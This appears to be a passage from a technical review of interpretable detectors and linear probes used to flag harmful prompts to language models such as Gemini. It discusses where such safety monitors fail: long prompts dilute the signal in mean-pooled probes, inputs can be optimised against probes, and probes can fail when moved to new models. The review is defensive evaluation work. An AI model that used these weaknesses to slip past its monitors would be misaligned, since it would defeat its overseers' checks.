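The features don't have to be learned. *FeatureLens*, the detector of doctored pictures from the first section, uses fixed formulas to calculate 51 numbers for each picture. Nine describe how the picture divides into coarse and fine detail, and 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. The other three are the density of edges, the strength of texture, and the picture's distance from a reference set of clean pictures.

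With a linear rule over these numbers, an auditor could recompute every step from the picture to the score, which is impossible with a concept bottleneck. The image classifier that the detector protects is still opaque, but the detector uses nothing from inside it. The auditor can't check the numbers by eye, however, because they include quantities such as the entropy of a photograph's frequencies.

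*FeatureLens*, however, tested nonlinear detectors: an SVM with a curved boundary, a small neural network, and XGBoost. XGBoost was at least 99.5 per cent accurate when training and testing used the same attack. When they used different attacks, XGBoost averaged about 95 per cent and the SVM about 97.

*FeatureLens* supports the idea of a linear detector with a theorem, but the proof covers only one clean picture and its doctored copy. If their features are φ and φ′, the proof uses φ′ − φ as the weights and places the boundary halfway between the two points. This works for any two points that differ, but it doesn't show that one set of weights can separate thousands of clean pictures from thousands of doctored ones. If doctoring adds fine detail to some pictures and removes it from others, a cut-off on fine detail can separate each picture from its own copy, but no single cut-off works for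 all of them. A developer who wants a readable detector has to fit a linear classifier to the 51 numbers and compare its accuracy with that of the nonlinear classifiers.

### Probes on a language model

A linear probe takes a language model's activations, one list for every token of a prompt, as its features. Logistic regression, which beat sparse autoencoder probes on most tasks in an earlier comparison, is a common way to fit one. A prompt has many tokens and needs only one score, so the developer has to combine them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for the simplest method, mean pooling. With the intercept included, it is

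score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

where n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, taken from one layer of the model.

The score is an average of token scores, so an auditor can list each token's contribution, as the table in the first section does for features. If three tokens score 2, −1 and 5, the prompt scores 2 before the intercept is added, and the third token contributed most. But the model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so a high score at one word may reflect the whole sentence up to that point.

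The auditor can read the probe's weights but learns little from them, because the activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Knowing that the weight on activation 2,071 is exactly 0.3 doesn't help the auditor predict which prompts the probe will flag.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but that information may only be which words the prompt uses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes for harmful requests with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos trained both on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a computer process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person.

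| | Text-only classifier | Probes on four models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on types of XSTest prompt left out of training | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| AUC on OR-Bench, written by other people | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

The probes clearly did better than the text-only classifier on XSTest, but their smallest advantage on OR-Bench was only 0.03. At their default cut-off of zero, they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts, compared with at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore respond partly to the appearance of harm. An auditor who tested them only on XSTest would have missed most of this, so a text-only baseline is worth running on at least one dataset that the developer didn't use for training.

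### Why a bound on the last layer is not a bound on the system

The dual-norm formula gives the smallest change to the features that reverses a linear classifier's decision. When a network computes the features, an attacker changes the network's input instead, and a small change to the input can cause a large change in the features.

Suppose the lender replaces the late-payments entry with a number that a neural network computes from bank statements. The refused applicant still has a score of 0.9 and the weight is still 1.2, so the decision flips if the number falls by 0.75. If, near this applicant, changing the statements by 0.01 lowers the number by 1, a change of 0.0075 to the statements is enough. An auditor who examined only the weights would still report that flipping the decision takes a change of 0.75.

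A bound on the whole system must account for the network. One approach uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the network has ten layers and each can at most double a change. The features can then change by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as the input, so a guarantee against feature changes smaller than 0.75 becomes a guarantee against input changes smaller than about 0.0007. Such guarantees are valid but often too weak to be useful. The smallest input change that flips the decision may be much larger, because there may be no input for which every layer doubles the change.

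The guarantee becomes exact if the features are themselves weighted sums of the input. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derive it for pictures compressed into a few components. Each component adds up the pixels with fixed weights, which form one row of a matrix W. A linear classifier on the components (a linear head) with weights u then has the score

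u·(Wx) + b = (Wᵀu)·x + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the pixels, with weights Wᵀu. No change of size ε can therefore reverse a correct decision if

- margin > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, for an L∞ attack
- margin > ε‖Wᵀu‖₂, for an L2 attack.

This certificate applies only when the feature step and the head are both linear and the margin exceeds the stated value for that case. With more than two classes, the winning class must pass the same test against every other class.

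Steunou and colleagues recommend sparse components, which use only a few pixels each. A component that weights all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit equally, with an L2 norm of 1, has an L1 norm of 28. If it uses only 5 per cent of the pixels, or about 39, the L1 norm falls to 6.2, so the same margin guarantees that the decision withstands an L∞ change 4.5 times as large. The L2 norm is still 1, so sparsity doesn't help against an L2 attack in this example. Steunou and colleagues expect sparsity to lower both norms, but their formulation fixes each component's L2 norm at 1, so sparsity doesn't automatically improve L2 robustness. They acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee large margins.

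The certificate does not cover the experiments, because they used a small neural network on top of the components instead of a linear head. On handwritten digits, under the fast gradient attack with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent with sparse components and fell below 80 per cent with ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was about 70 per cent with sparse components and close to random guessing with ordinary ones. These results are good evidence that sparse components help against the attacks tested, but they do not guarantee anything against a stronger attack. The only bound that still applies is the looser one based on the Lipschitz constant.

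### Whether named concepts make a model harder to attack

A concept bottleneck might still be more robust in practice even without a useful bound, and Hoedt and colleagues tested this on their music model. Because the model predicts ratings instead of classes, they couldn't count flipped decisions, so they measured how much an attack increased the average error. The attacker could change each value in the spectrogram by up to 0.001.

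They compared five kinds of model and trained each one ten times. Correlations with the true emotion ratings are for unaltered music.

| Model | Correlation | Increase in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | Large |
| Black box with seven unnamed numbers before the last layer | 0.70 | Large |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.67 | Much smaller |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | Much smaller |
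| Black box with seven unnamed numbers, adversarially trained | 0.66 | Much smaller |

The differences between the concept model and the two ordinary black boxes were highly significant (t = 13.0 and 12.1). The concept model was about as robust as the adversarially trained models and lost about as much accuracy on unaltered music, but it did not require the extra computation of generating attacks during training.

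The linear layer can't explain the result, because one of the fragile black boxes had the same layer. That model differed from the concept model only in being trained without the musicians' ratings. Learning named concepts may explain the result, but the ratings came with thousands of extra recordings, which might have helped even with other labels. A fairer comparison would train the black box on the same recordings with a different task.

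The t values also look too high, because the analysis appears to treat ten training runs on each of the roughly 36 test excerpts as 360 independent results. Hoedt and colleagues caution that they studied only one model and one task. Their result is a reason to test other concept models under attack, but a developer can't assume that a bottleneck of named concepts will protect a loan or medical model.

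### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google language model. Having a second language model check every prompt could double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the second model.

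The probes were trained mainly on short prompts and tested on several kinds of data, including conversations and prompts of up to about a million tokens. The error in the table below is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Design | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
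|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 6.18% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 2.04% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The separate error rates are a safer guide than the weighted errors. Applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives about 12 per cent for the mean-pooled probe, not 6.18, which makes it worse than the moving-average probe.

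False alarms are weighted heavily because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks. On short prompts, the mean-pooled linear probe would catch about 86 of them. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is 1.05 per cent, so it would also flag about 10,500 harmless prompts, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The mean-pooled probe missed almost every long attack because averaging dilutes the signal. If the tokens of a harmful request score 5 on average and the tokens of ordinary code score −1, a 100-token request scores 5 by itself but −0.999 when combined with 900,000 tokens of code. The probe's weights are the same in both cases, so an auditor who had tested it only on short prompts could not detect this failure by inspecting them.

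The moving-average probe gives each token the same kind of linear score, then takes the highest value of a running average of those scores. It missed few long attacks, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of these averages, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. Because the probe takes a maximum, the prompt's score is no longer a linear function of the activations.

The selected probe is further from linear. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens using weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest average. An automated search found another nonlinear design with a similar error of 2.53 per cent. The selected probe beat both linear probes in every one of the researchers' resampled comparisons. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had an error of 2.38 per cent but cost 22 times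 as much to train. For this task, the readable linear probes were useful as baselines but not good enough to be the final product.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe classifies cases that it scores very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because an attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the language model.

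The findings contributed to probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini services. But probes of every design remain vulnerable to inputs optimised against them.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a linear probe as the first stage of a more complex classifier. If the probability from the linear score is close to a half, the classifier adds terms that multiply pairs of activations, then terms that multiply three, and so on. These products can express patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as a request being harmful only when two activations are both high or both low.

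Suppose the developer accepts any probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. A linear score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the calculation stops there. A score of 0.5 gives 0.62, so the classifier adds the products of pairs of activations. Decisions that stop at the first stage are purely linear, and an auditor can break them down token by token. The rest also depend on these products, and a model with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million possible pairs. On some language models and some categories of harmful prompt, adding the products improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent over a linear probe. Using them only for uncertain prompts worked about as well as using them for every prompt.

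### When the model or the data changes

Developers often replace language models, and a probe trained on the old model may not work on the new one. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model made by distillation, which trains the base model on text written by a stronger model. The other was the developer's own chat model, which was trained further to follow instructions.

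He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated.

| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 31° to 35° | 17° to 34° |
| Change in AUC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The AUC hardly changed even though the directions moved a lot, partly for a geometric reason. If the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, and each class were spread equally in all directions, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation that a new probe could achieve, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the distilled models the old probes kept more, between 88 and 98 per cent, probably because some of the movement was at right angles to their weights and so had no effect on their scores.

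A moderate loss of separation also lowers the AUC only slightly when it is already high. If the scores are normally distributed, losing a tenth of the separation reduces an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.91. The classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors, which offset some of that loss.

Tsatsos doesn't claim that the old probes are equivalent on the new models. The intervals for individual distilled models are consistent with a fall in AUC of up to 0.045, and he warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. All the distilled models also came from one developer's recipe.

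A probe's decisions can change even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks prompts. At the default cut-off, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. New data caused a larger problem. A cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An auditor who reuses a probe therefore has to reset its cut-off using labelled examples from the new setting.

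Moving a probe between unrelated models is harder. Two models trained separately may hold similar information, but activation 2,071 in one has no connection with activation 2,071 in the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary linear probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations per layer.

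One method for transferring a probe between models describes each prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. It runs the same 300 or 600 anchors through every model and measures the angle between the prompt's activations and each anchor's. Feature 17 is then the angle to anchor 17 in every model, so a probe trained on the angles in one model can run on another without labelled data from the second model.

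This also gives the auditor features with some meaning, since anchor 17 is a text anyone can read. The auditor still can't tell why the model's activations place a prompt near that text. Because the angles are nonlinear functions of the activations, the probe is linear only in the angles, and this portable design loses some of a linear probe's simplicity.

Bakker and Louizos report how much of the AUC above 0.5 each probe kept on a new model. They chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels.

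| Task | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Predicting which answer a model will choose in a quiz | 99.1% |
| Predicting the correct answer in a quiz | 90.7% |
| Detecting unsafe exchanges | 85.0% |
| Predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct | 88.1% |

For one set of unsafe exchanges, for example, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The losses were larger with false alarms limited to 10 per cent, which is closer to how a monitor operates.

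Changing the data as well gave mixed results. Probes moved from one mathematics dataset to another on the same model had an AUC of 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 without. When the model changed too, the AUC with anchors was 0.705. For unsafe exchanges, anchors did not help when only the data changed. When both the data and the model changed, the AUC was 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other.

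In some cases transfer failed completely, which the averages do not show. On a quiz about common misconceptions, every transferred probe was close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the model that answered worst. On mathematics problems, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. The activations therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed. The auditor could not have predicted this failure from the probe, which had worked on the other models, and would have needed labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B to discover it.
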